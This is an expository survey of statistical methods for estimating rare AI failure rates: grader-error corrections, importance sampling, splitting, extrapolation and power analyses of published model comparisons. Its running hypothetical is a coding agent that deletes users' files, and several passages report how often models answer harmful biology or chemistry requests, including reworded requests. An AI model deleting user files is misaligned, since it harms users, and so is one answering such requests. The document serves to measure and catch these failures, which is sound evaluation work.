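With 1 failure in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%, ordinary PPI needs ten times as many human labels as using human labels alone, and PPI++ saves only 7%. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the share of labels PPI++ saves is roughly the squared correlation between human and machine labels. For rare failures, this is approximately the grader's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are correct. Because 92% of the flags here are false, the saving can't be more than 8%. Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and discarding the grader below 0.2. At this failure rate, those thresholds correspond to false-positive rates of about 0.1% and 0.3%.

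The same power analysis covers rate ratios. To detect that the deadline doubles deletions, PPI++ needs about 22,200 human labels per arm if the grader's false-positive rate is 1%, 12,800 if it is 0.1% and 4,300 if it is 0.01%. The two-stage design needs far fewer because people read only flagged trials. PPI's advantage is that it stays valid if the grader misses more failures in one arm than in the other.

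Published tests of these corrections mostly involve common outcomes. Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated true rates between 10% and 90%, then tried the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They calibrated the methods on 10% of the human choices and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had about the right coverage, while those from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide.

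*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that the human labels support. This adds some bias but reduces variance. A version that treats trials differently according to the grader's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

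None of these methods can make up for failures missing from the human-graded sample. A random sample of 1,000 coding trials contains one deletion on average, which is too few for the variance formulas to be reliable.

### Asking the same grader again

Graders tend to repeat their mistakes, so running a grader several times per trial reduces errors less than it would if each judgment were independent. With independent judgments, a grader with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag a good trial in all three of its runs only once in a million trials.

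Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and human labels were used as the ground truth. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. Zhang and Martinez measured the correlation between repeated judgments separately for right and wrong answers, so that real differences between the two groups wouldn't inflate it.

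On the 150 items that were evenly split between right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design effect formula, ten judgments of one item provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments, and unlimited repetition could not have raised this above two.

Treating the judgments as independent also made the graders look more accurate than they were. Statistical models can estimate error rates without human labels by assuming that a verdict a grader keeps repeating is probably right. In all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and dataset, a model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% interval never contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers. A beta-binomial model, which allows for correlated judgments, produced intervals that contained that rate in 90% of cases on the balanced items. It did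 worse on a harder set, mainly where the grader was no better than chance.

If the correlation between runs is 0.7, about the median in the study, a beta-binomial model gives a 0.58% chance that all three runs wrongly flag a good trial. Requiring all three to agree therefore cuts false positives by only 42%, from 1% to 0.58%. The new models and instructions probably contributed much to the large improvement at MagicSchool, along with the repeated runs.

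Repeating a prompt also does not reveal errors caused by its wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 graders pairs of differently worded instructions for the same decision. On all four tasks, rewording the prompt changed more verdicts than repeating it.

A second grader helps because it doesn't share all of the first one's biases. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separated the sources of variation in 350,000 scores that language models gave to AI systems. One source was a grader's tendency to favor particular systems, which contributes σ²/J to the variance for J graders. A second grader halves this term if the two are independent, but more test items or repeated runs can't reduce it. On the benchmark MT-Bench, two graders with 30 items were as reliable as one grader with 77, and one grader could not reach a slightly higher level of reliability with any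 number of items.

Graders from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, so a second version of the same model is a weaker check than a model from another family. When MagicSchool had a different model re-examine 140,000 reported failures, the second model confirmed only 6% of them. A single grader's flags can therefore depend heavily on the choice of grader, though this result doesn't show which model was right.

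### When errors differ between conditions

The ratio calculations so far assume the grader is equally accurate in both arms. A deadline might make the agent's messages shorter or more abrupt, and a grader might flag such messages as suspicious.

Suppose the deadline has no effect on deletions but raises the grader's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2%. The flag rate rises from 1.09% to 1.29%, a ratio of 1.18. A real doubling of deletions would produce a ratio of only 1.08, and with 222,000 trials per arm the false increase would be highly statistically significant. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.9% instead, a real doubling would not show up in the flag rate. Running more trials would not correct either error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

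Correcting both arms with the same error rates makes the problem worse. In the first case, the corrected rates would be 1.0 and 3.2 per 1,000, so the harmless deadline would appear to triple deletions.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports errors of this kind in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but grades from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

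Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, along with the difference between the two values, as a warning sign. This check is too coarse for rare failures. In the deadline example, s − f is 0.890 in one arm and 0.888 in the other, a difference too small to detect with a calibration set of ordinary size.

A grader can also have such a bias even when it agrees closely with people overall. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a grader that favored long answers agreed closely with human scores, but its scores showed no benefit from a prompt that made the answers shorter and better. PPI recovered the improvement with just 15 random human labels for each version. So few were enough because every label carried information about quality, whereas 15 random coding trials would almost certainly contain no deletions.

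For the coding agent, the two-stage design is again the more practical protection. Once people have checked every flag, a difference in false-positive rates no longer matters, but a difference in sensitivity still does. If the grader caught 90% of deletions without the deadline and 45% with it, the numbers of confirmed deletions would be equal even if the deadline doubled the true rate. The developer can reduce this risk by removing the deadline from each transcript before grading it, or by grading a record of which files changed instead of the agent's own account.

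## Sampling methods that make rare failures frequent

Direct sampling produces failures only as often as the system fails, however good the grader is. Because k failures give a relative standard error of about 1/√k, estimating a failure rate p with a relative standard error of r takes about 1/(p · r²) trials. For p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10%, that is about 10¹¹ trials, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes.

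Several methods reduce the number of samples needed by making failures more frequent during the test and then correcting the estimate. Each relies on an assumption that direct sampling doesn't need, and the test results often can't show whether that assumption holds.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester runs a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often than the model under test. Each failure then counts for less, depending on how much likelier the proposal made it. If the tested model produces output y with probability P(y) and the proposal produces it with probability Q(y), the estimated failure rate from N trials is

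(1/N) × the sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the trials that failed

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the trial's weight. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. When an agent uses tools, the tools' replies are equally likely under both models, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio.

Suppose the coding agent deletes files in two ways: when it clears a temporary folder (0.6 per 1,000 trials) and when it resets the repository (0.4 per 1,000). The table compares a good proposal with a poor one.

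| | Folder deletions | Reset deletions |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per 1,000 trials | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Good proposal, rate per 1,000 | 300 | 200 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Poor proposal, rate per 1,000 | 500 | 0.01 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0012 | 40 |

In 1,000 trials, the good proposal produces about 500 failures, and the estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001, the true rate. The estimate's relative standard error is about 3%. Direct sampling would need about a million trials for the same precision.

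The poor proposal makes folder deletions very common but almost never resets the repository. In 99% of 1,000-trial tests, it produces no reset deletions, so the estimate is about 0.6 per 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.64. In the other 1%, a single reset deletion with a weight of 40 raises the estimate to about 41 per 1,000. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all tests equals the true rate, but nearly every developer who used it would get a rate 40% too low.

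Yang and colleagues give a variance formula that explains the difference. If the proposal fails in a share h of its trials, the relative variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × [(1 − h)/h + D/h]

D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different kinds of failure. For each kind, we square its share of the tested model's failures and divide by its share of the proposal's failures. D is the sum of these values minus 1. The good proposal has D = 0 and a relative variance of 1/N. The poor one has D ≈ 8,000 and a relative variance of about 16,000/N, which is 16 times that of direct sampling.

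The usual check on the weights wouldn't reveal this. Testers calculate (Σw)²/Σw² over the failures, a form of effective sample size that drops when a few large weights dominate. In 99% of tests with the poor proposal, all the failures have the same weight, so the check gives a perfect score. Yang and colleagues warn that a good score can't show that the proposal covers failures the test never produced.

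The estimate is also biased if the proposal can never produce some kind of failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the proposal to give a positive probability to every output the tested model can produce. Mixing in some of the tested model's probabilities at each token guarantees this. Mixing limits the weights, but a test can still miss the failures that the original proposal couldn't produce. If the developer drew 10% of trials from the unmodified agent, no weight could exceed 10, but a 1,000-trial test would still have only about a 5% chance of including a reset deletion.

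### What importance sampling has achieved

Angell and colleagues used modified copies of five open models as proposals and estimated how often each model would answer particular harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer trials. About 500 trials were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. The comparison couldn't test rates much lower than that, because the direct estimates came from 10,000 trials per request and the researchers left out requests that had produced no failures.

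Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate another way. One type of event was a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. For each output, they added up the probabilities that the model gave the token at each step until it first appeared. On average, this sum equals the event's probability, and every output contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears.

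A separate proposal was trained for each event. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 trials were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million trials. After accounting for training the proposal, the saving was about 950-fold.

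For more common events, training the proposal took more compute than it saved. When the event was three words appearing in order, with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, the whole procedure took about 59 times as much compute as direct sampling. The two methods took nearly equal compute at 3 in 100,000, and direct sampling took 35 times as much at 1.25 in a million. By these results, the coding agent's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high to justify training a proposal.

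Agents also write far more than 50 tokens, which makes the weights harder to control. If a proposal's probabilities differ from the tested model's by 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 21,000.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare outputs without building a proposal model. They start from one output, cut it at a random point and have the tested model rewrite the rest. They accept or reject each rewrite by a rule that favors outputs with extreme scores by a known amount, so reweighting can recover the original rates. With a small model trained on children's stories, they estimated how often it produces hard-to-read text, well beyond the range that direct sampling reached with the same number of tokens.

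The rewriting needs a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the failure. It can also get stuck, because each rewrite keeps part of the previous output. Yang and colleagues tried it on their single-token events, using 1.38 times as much computation as their own method, and found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Splitting

Splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose the coding agent decides to clean up in 1 of 10 trials, writes a destructive command in 1 of 10 of those, and runs it on a user's file in 1 of 10 of those. The deletion rate is then

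0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The developer can estimate each factor separately by restarting trials from the points where the previous stage succeeded. With 1,000 independent restarts per stage, the relative variance is about 3 × 9/1,000 = 0.027, which gives a relative standard error of 16%, compared with 58% for 3,000 direct trials. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a rate of 1 in a million split into six such stages, the variance is about 3,000 times lower than with direct sampling.

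These figures are a best case because restarts from the same point form a cluster and tend to have similar outcomes. The stages must also include every route to a deletion, or the estimate will be too low.

Weighted Ensemble sampling, the method that Liu and colleagues adapted to language models, avoids the second problem by keeping some trials on every route:

1. Start N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
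2. Let the unmodified model extend each output by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial outputs into groups according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Resample within each group so that all groups have about the same number of outputs, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

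For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 partial outputs look risky. Step 4 turns them into 500 outputs with a weight of 0.00002 each, while the other 990 become 500 outputs with a weight of 0.00198 each. If 50 of the risky outputs end in a deletion, the estimated deletion rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. But one deletion among the other outputs would add 0.00198 and almost triple the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000 on one prompt. With random groups, the method was only 0.18 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by how toxic the text already looked raised this to 0.38. The best version, which grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by toxicity, was 2.16 times as efficient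 as direct sampling. Even with this version, the standard deviation of a single estimate from 14,336 outputs was 1.6 times the rate.

A twofold gain is modest, especially since the researchers tried many groupings. But the method's outputs can be reused if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues set up two importance-sampling methods for a strict definition of toxicity, then reused the samples with a looser one. Both estimates were about 60% below the direct count because the proposals had undersampled the newly included failures. Weighted Ensemble estimates were within 15% of the direct count.

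### Rare outputs from random inputs

The examples so far estimate how often the model's random choices lead to failure on a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) varies the input instead. The model always picks its most probable next token, and the paper estimates how often a random input leads it to pick a particular token.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reuses this benchmark, which uses small models and 256 tokens per input distribution, with token probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce a given token, but for the rarest tokens they often find none and return an estimate of zero.

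Their other method, quadratic logit decomposition, works with activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 10,000 recorded activations give 100 million combinations. This treats the parts as independent, which is not quite true, and the estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

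The paper's own method is adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets its levels from the data. It scores each activation by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It keeps the highest-scoring activations, replaces the rest with copies of them, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current level. The estimate is the product of the fractions of activations that survive each level. This estimate depends on a fitted distribution of activations, so it can be wrong if that distribution's tails are wrong. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any real input.

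The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason to accept these approximations. Nobody can search all possible inputs thoroughly enough to find every catastrophic behavior, so a method that doesn't need to find a failing input could detect some that a search would miss. The evidence is still limited to models with one to four layers and a single output token.

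### Extrapolation

A tester can also measure a failure where it is frequent and extrapolate to where it is rare. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, created a series of intermediate models between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe version. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly towards the original model, so they fitted a line to the models that failed often and extended it to the original.

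The thirtyfold saving was in predicting which prompts, among those that had produced no failures in 100 trials, would produce at least one in 100,000. This result doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate, because a method can rank prompts well while getting every rate wrong by the same factor.

ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), from Reichherzer and colleagues, needs graded trials at only one point on the line. It uses two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), either from before and after fine-tuning or from two different times during it.

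1. Define a path of models along the direction in which fine-tuning changed the token probabilities. The fine-tuned model is at position −1, the base model is at 0, and failures become more frequent at higher positions.
2. Scan the path without grading anything, measuring how far the outputs diverge from the base model's. Use this to choose an anchor, a position α where failures are frequent but the trend hasn't started to level off.
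3. Grade 1,024 trials at the anchor and record the failure rate F. For each failure, calculate how quickly the log-probability of that output rises along the path. The average is s, the slope of the log failure rate.
4. Estimate the failure rate at any position β as F · e^(s(β − α)).

In the paper's main example, the anchor was at 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 trials there failed, or 12.1%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so with a slope of 1.5 its estimated rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or 3.2 per 100,000. With a slope of 1.3, it would be 9.5 per 100,000. Over this distance, an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three.

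Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, in code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. This is a strong result for about 1,000 graded trials per anchor, though the ungraded scan took more trials than the grading. Some direct counts had as few as five failures, so part of the disagreement is probably noise in the counts. All the tests used one small model and short pieces of code.

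The largest errors were an estimate eight times too low and one five times too high, both for code that could fail in several ways. ALE also produces an importance-sampling estimate from the same trials as a cross-check. For one function, the anchor trials contained none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model wrote, and the importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low while the extrapolation was 31% too high. When the anchor trials contained nearly all the relevant failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right because both come from the same failures.

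Extrapolation can miss a kind of failure too. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post describes a hypothetical model that uses one insult once in a million trials and another once in 100,000. If the less safe version uses only the first insult, extrapolation gives a rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

### Forecasts from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates each test prompt's failure probability and uses the ten highest to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that if p is the worst prompt's failure probability, −ln(−ln p) should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

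Suppose that 1 in 100 prompts has a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 prompts has a failure probability of at least 1 in 1,000. If p is the failure probability of the worst prompt in a sample, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts should reduce −ln p by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each of the next two tenfold increases also reduces it by a quarter, it falls to about 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2% of the time.

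The paper tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. For the worst prompt, in tests that also included other numbers of prompts, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and about a third were too low. In most of these tests, the failure was one specific output whose probability the researchers could calculate directly. Angell and colleagues replaced that probability with importance-sampling estimates, which cover any output that a grader counts as a failure.

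The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Even if they do, a small test set can miss a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were of such a type, a set of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the method tends to overpredict, but it can underpredict when the test set misses such prompts.

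### Scoring the estimates

Which method looks best can depend on the scoring rule, because methods make different kinds of errors. The table gives the penalty under four rules.

| Scoring rule | Estimate ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Squared log error (base 10) | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 6.7 | Infinite |
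| Shifted-power loss, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Large but finite |

Squared relative error barely penalizes a method that always returns zero, and it is unstable because a single estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the total. Yang and colleagues instead report the 95th percentile of the absolute log error. With 128 trials per estimate, this was 1.17 orders of magnitude for their method on the rarest GPT-2 events, so about 95% of estimates were off by no more than a factor of 15.

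The shifted-power loss comes from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

multiplied by p^(α − 2), so that the same relative error costs about the same at any rate. (The table leaves out the small effect of ε on nonzero estimates.) The constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A value of α above 1.5 penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and α = 2 with no ε gives the Itakura–Saito loss. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a tester gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

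On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition at α = 1.5 on two of the three models and tied on the third. The ranking reversed at α = 2, because that setting penalizes overestimates much less. A developer deciding whether to release a system might reasonably prefer the method that errs high, but when comparing two conditions, errors in either direction are equally harmful.

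The benchmark's ground-truth rates are also uncertain. They come from 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times, so its estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 48%.

### Access and prompts

| Method | What the tester needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from both models, and usually the model's weights to build the proposal | Rate on one prompt |
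| Rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs only, plus a score that rises toward failure | Rate on one prompt |
| Weighted Ensemble | The ability to continue partial outputs, and activations for the best grouping | Rate on one prompt |
| Splitting on activations | Activations and the final layer's weights | Rate of one token over random inputs |
| ALE | Token probabilities from two checkpoints with the same tokenizer | Rate on one prompt or a set of prompts |
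| Extreme-value forecast | A failure probability for each test prompt | Risk from the worst of many prompts |

Developers have all of this for their own models, but an outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers has few options besides direct sampling.

An accurate failure rate for one prompt may be a poor predictor of the rate for others. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated failure rate often changed by orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

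Variation between prompts also limits how much these methods can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose, as before, that 1% of prompts cause all the coding agent's deletions, and that each of these prompts causes one in 10% of runs. Direct sampling with one run per prompt needs 96,000 prompts to estimate the overall rate to within ±20%. A method that gave the exact rate for every prompt it tested would still need about 9,500, because the share of vulnerable prompts in the sample varies by chance. The reduction is therefore at most tenfold unless the method also samples vulnerable prompts more often.

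### Using these methods for ratios

An estimate accurate to within a factor of three normally can't show that a deadline doubles the failure rate. On short expressions, ALE's estimates typically differed from the direct counts by a factor of 1.78 in either direction (one standard deviation on a log scale). If the errors with and without the deadline were independent, a true ratio of 2 could easily be estimated as anything from 0.4 to 10. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would require a correlation above 0.9 between the two errors.

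Using the same proposal and the same prompts in both arms can make the errors cancel, but only if the deadline affects all kinds of failure equally. Suppose the developer uses the poor proposal from the earlier example, which almost never produces reset deletions, and the deadline doubles the total rate:

| What the deadline increases | True rates per 1,000 | Typical estimates per 1,000 | Estimated ratio |
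|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of deletion equally | 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Only folder deletions | 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.6 and 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Only reset deletions | 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.0 |

More trials would make each of these ratios more precise but would not correct the wrong ones. If a perfect proposal produced failures in half the trials in each arm, a few dozen trials per arm would be enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate. The main obstacle is therefore that proposals miss failures, rather than sampling noise.

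ALE is better suited to comparing its own two checkpoints, because both estimates use the same anchor. Its formula gives e^s as the ratio of the base model's failure rate to the fine-tuned model's. The slope error of 0.2 that tripled the fine-tuned model's estimated rate changes this ratio by only 22%. The ratio can still be wrong if the true relationship is not linear.

For four of its function-writing tasks, the paper lists exactly one earlier and one later checkpoint. By direct count, the failure rates in these pairs differed by factors of about 13 to 150. ALE's estimates of those ratios were off by factors of 1.1, 1.5, 1.6 and 3.8. Errors of that size don't matter much when the true ratio is 150, but the three largest could hide or greatly exaggerate a doubling.

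For smaller ratios, these methods may be more useful for choosing prompts than for measuring the effect. If the developer could identify the 1% of prompts that cause deletions, the rates on those prompts would be 10% without the deadline and 20% with it. Direct sampling would then need about 210 trials per arm, instead of 24,500, to detect the doubling on those prompts. The developer should screen prompts both with and without the deadline, since the deadline may cause deletions on additional prompts, and then run fresh trials for the comparison.

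## How well powered published AI comparisons are

Most published comparisons of AI systems concern errors far more common than 1 in 1,000, which makes differences easier to detect. But many of them are still too small to reliably detect differences of the size researchers report.

Card and colleagues published the first broad evidence in 2020, using papers from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for tasks such as translation and answering questions. Most of the papers did not report a significance test on the test set, so the team had to estimate power from other information.

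### Accuracy on standard tests

Researchers at the time compared nearly all new models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Card and colleagues simulated such comparisons using McNemar's test. The simulation's inputs are the likely gain in accuracy and the share of items on which the models agree.

One regression, fitted to 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers, used the task and the older model's accuracy to predict the likely gain. Another, fitted to the answers of 10 strong models, predicted agreement. The second regression explained 97% of the variance, compared with 69% for the first.

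They then predicted the power to detect each improvement the papers reported, using a regression fitted without that improvement. Only 46% of the improvements had at least 80% power, and about 51% would have been statistically significant.

The next table restates their results for seven GLUE test sets as errors. The detectable gain is the minimum detectable effect when comparing a new model with the best model of May 2020.

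| Test set | Items | Errors by the best model | Detectable gain (points) | Share of errors removed | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 8 | 5.26 | 96% | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 138 | 1.62 | 20% | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 51 | 1.02 | 36% | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 249 | 1.23 | 15% | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 137 | 0.55 | 22% | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 823 | 0.67 | 8% | 0.97 |
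| QQP | 390,965 | 35,200 | 0.11 | 1% | 0.36 |

On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, a new model needed a gain of 1.62 points, but papers claimed an average gain of 0.63. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the best model was wrong 2.8% of the time, so a gain of 1.02 points would mean removing more than a third of its errors.

Although QNLI has three times as many items as MRPC, the best models made almost the same number of errors on both, and the detectable gain removes about a fifth of the errors on each. A test set therefore becomes less useful for comparing models as they improve. If the best model failed on only 1 in 1,000 items, it would make about two errors on a set the size of SST-2, and a model that made no errors would have only about a 1% chance of testing as significantly better.

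### Translation and human ratings

Card and colleagues estimated that a machine translation comparison using 2,000 sentences, a typical size, has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point between two systems. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The usual test swaps the two systems' translations of randomly chosen sentences and checks how much the difference in scores changes. Card and colleagues estimated the size of these changes from four comparisons of English–German systems.

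Studies that used human ratings had less power. The researchers found 117 comparisons between a new model and the best older one in 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading NLP conference. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. The researchers used several larger datasets, in which many people had rated the same texts, to estimate how much raters and items vary.

When ratings vary by a typical amount, that design has adequate power only if the true difference is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a five-point scale). It is underpowered for differences of 0.05 even when ratings vary unusually little. Many papers also left out information needed to judge their power, and 34% of the experiments didn't state how many ratings each item received.

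### Benchmarks with language-model graders

Many researchers have since replaced human raters with language models. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 that might compare systems this way and found 628. He coded a random sample of 312, of which 227 made such a comparison. Sixty of the headline improvements in those 227 papers used scores that could be converted to a scale from 0 to 5, and their median was 0.28 points.

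Anand calculated detectable differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, from the same 350,000 scores used to show how graders favor particular systems. Each is 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would be significant only half the time. With 80% power, the detectable differences are about 0.59 to 1.77 points.

The comparison is most direct for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, because Anand measured its noise. All 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than its detectable difference of 0.54 points, and the median improvement was 0.17 points. Many of the other 43 claimed improvements came from benchmarks that only one paper had used and whose noise nobody has measured. Anand therefore treats the overall share of improvements below the detectable difference, 60% to 73%, as an upper bound.

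The MT-Bench result may also be somewhat too pessimistic. The noise estimate comes from 42 combinations of models and prompts, including old and new models from different companies. Many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a grader probably reacts to those two more similarly than to unrelated models.

Another 53 papers reported how often a grader preferred one system's answer to another's. The median gain was 7.0 percentage points. With one grader and the benchmarks' usual 500 to 805 prompts, the smallest detectable difference is about 10 points, and 37 of the 53 gains were below it. With two graders, 27 gains were too small to detect. Anand also found that a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first, a bias larger than the median gain. Only 16% of the papers controlled for the order of the answers.

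### Leaderboards

Kotawala examined two public leaderboards. The first covered five small open models on four benchmarks, giving 40 pairs. The second covered neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, giving nine pairs. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions a paired test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A pair counted as unresolved if the benchmark had fewer questions than that.

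By this standard, 11 of the 40 pairs on the first leaderboard and 4 of the 9 on the second were unresolved. On the first leaderboard, all seven gaps of up to 2 percentage points were unresolved, and all 23 gaps above 5 points were resolved.

The standard is stricter than an ordinary 5% significance test. Because it uses the observed gap, it in effect requires that gap to be at least 2.80 standard errors, or a p-value below about 0.005. The gap between the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro has a p-value of about 0.007, so it fails this standard but would pass a 5% test, which would leave three of the nine gaps too small instead of four.

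Grouping the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. The largest change was for the fourth and fifth models, which were 6.6 points apart. About 430 questions are enough to detect that gap if the questions are independent. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the number needed to 13,621. As with templates, the correction applies only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects.

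A gap between two models can also lose significance after correction for testing many pairs. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the MMLU scores of nine models in Meta's Llama 3 paper. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, each of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking would be significant if it were the only one tested. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight are no longer significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A paired test might have shown more of the gaps to be significant, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores and couldn't run one.

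### Claims that two models are equivalent

Developers often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, then report that its performance is practically unchanged. To support that claim, they have to choose a margin beforehand and show that the true difference is smaller than that margin in either direction; finding no significant difference isn't enough.

The required number of items depends mainly on d, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is correct. If the models are truly equal, 80% power takes about

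n ≈ 8.56 × d/m²

The same calculation applies to rare failures. Suppose the coding agent's developer wants to show that an update changes the agent's deletion rate, 1 per 1,000 trials, by no more than 0.5 per 1,000. If the two versions fail independently, d is about 0.002, and the developer needs about 68,500 prompts.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims of equivalence from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance, and ten gave no number, only descriptions such as "negligible". None came with the item-by-item results needed to repeat the comparison on the same tasks.

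Test size was less of a problem. Eleven of the claims gave enough information to assess, and by Singh's calculation ten of those used enough items for a margin of 2 percentage points. However, the calculation uses a multiplier of 6.18 where it should use 8.56. This gives only 60% power when the models are equal, because the test has to rule out differences larger than the margin in both directions. The correct number of items is about 39% higher, and some of the ten claims may not meet it.

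Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. About 71% could show neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. A compressed coding agent could likewise delete files as often as the original but on different prompts.

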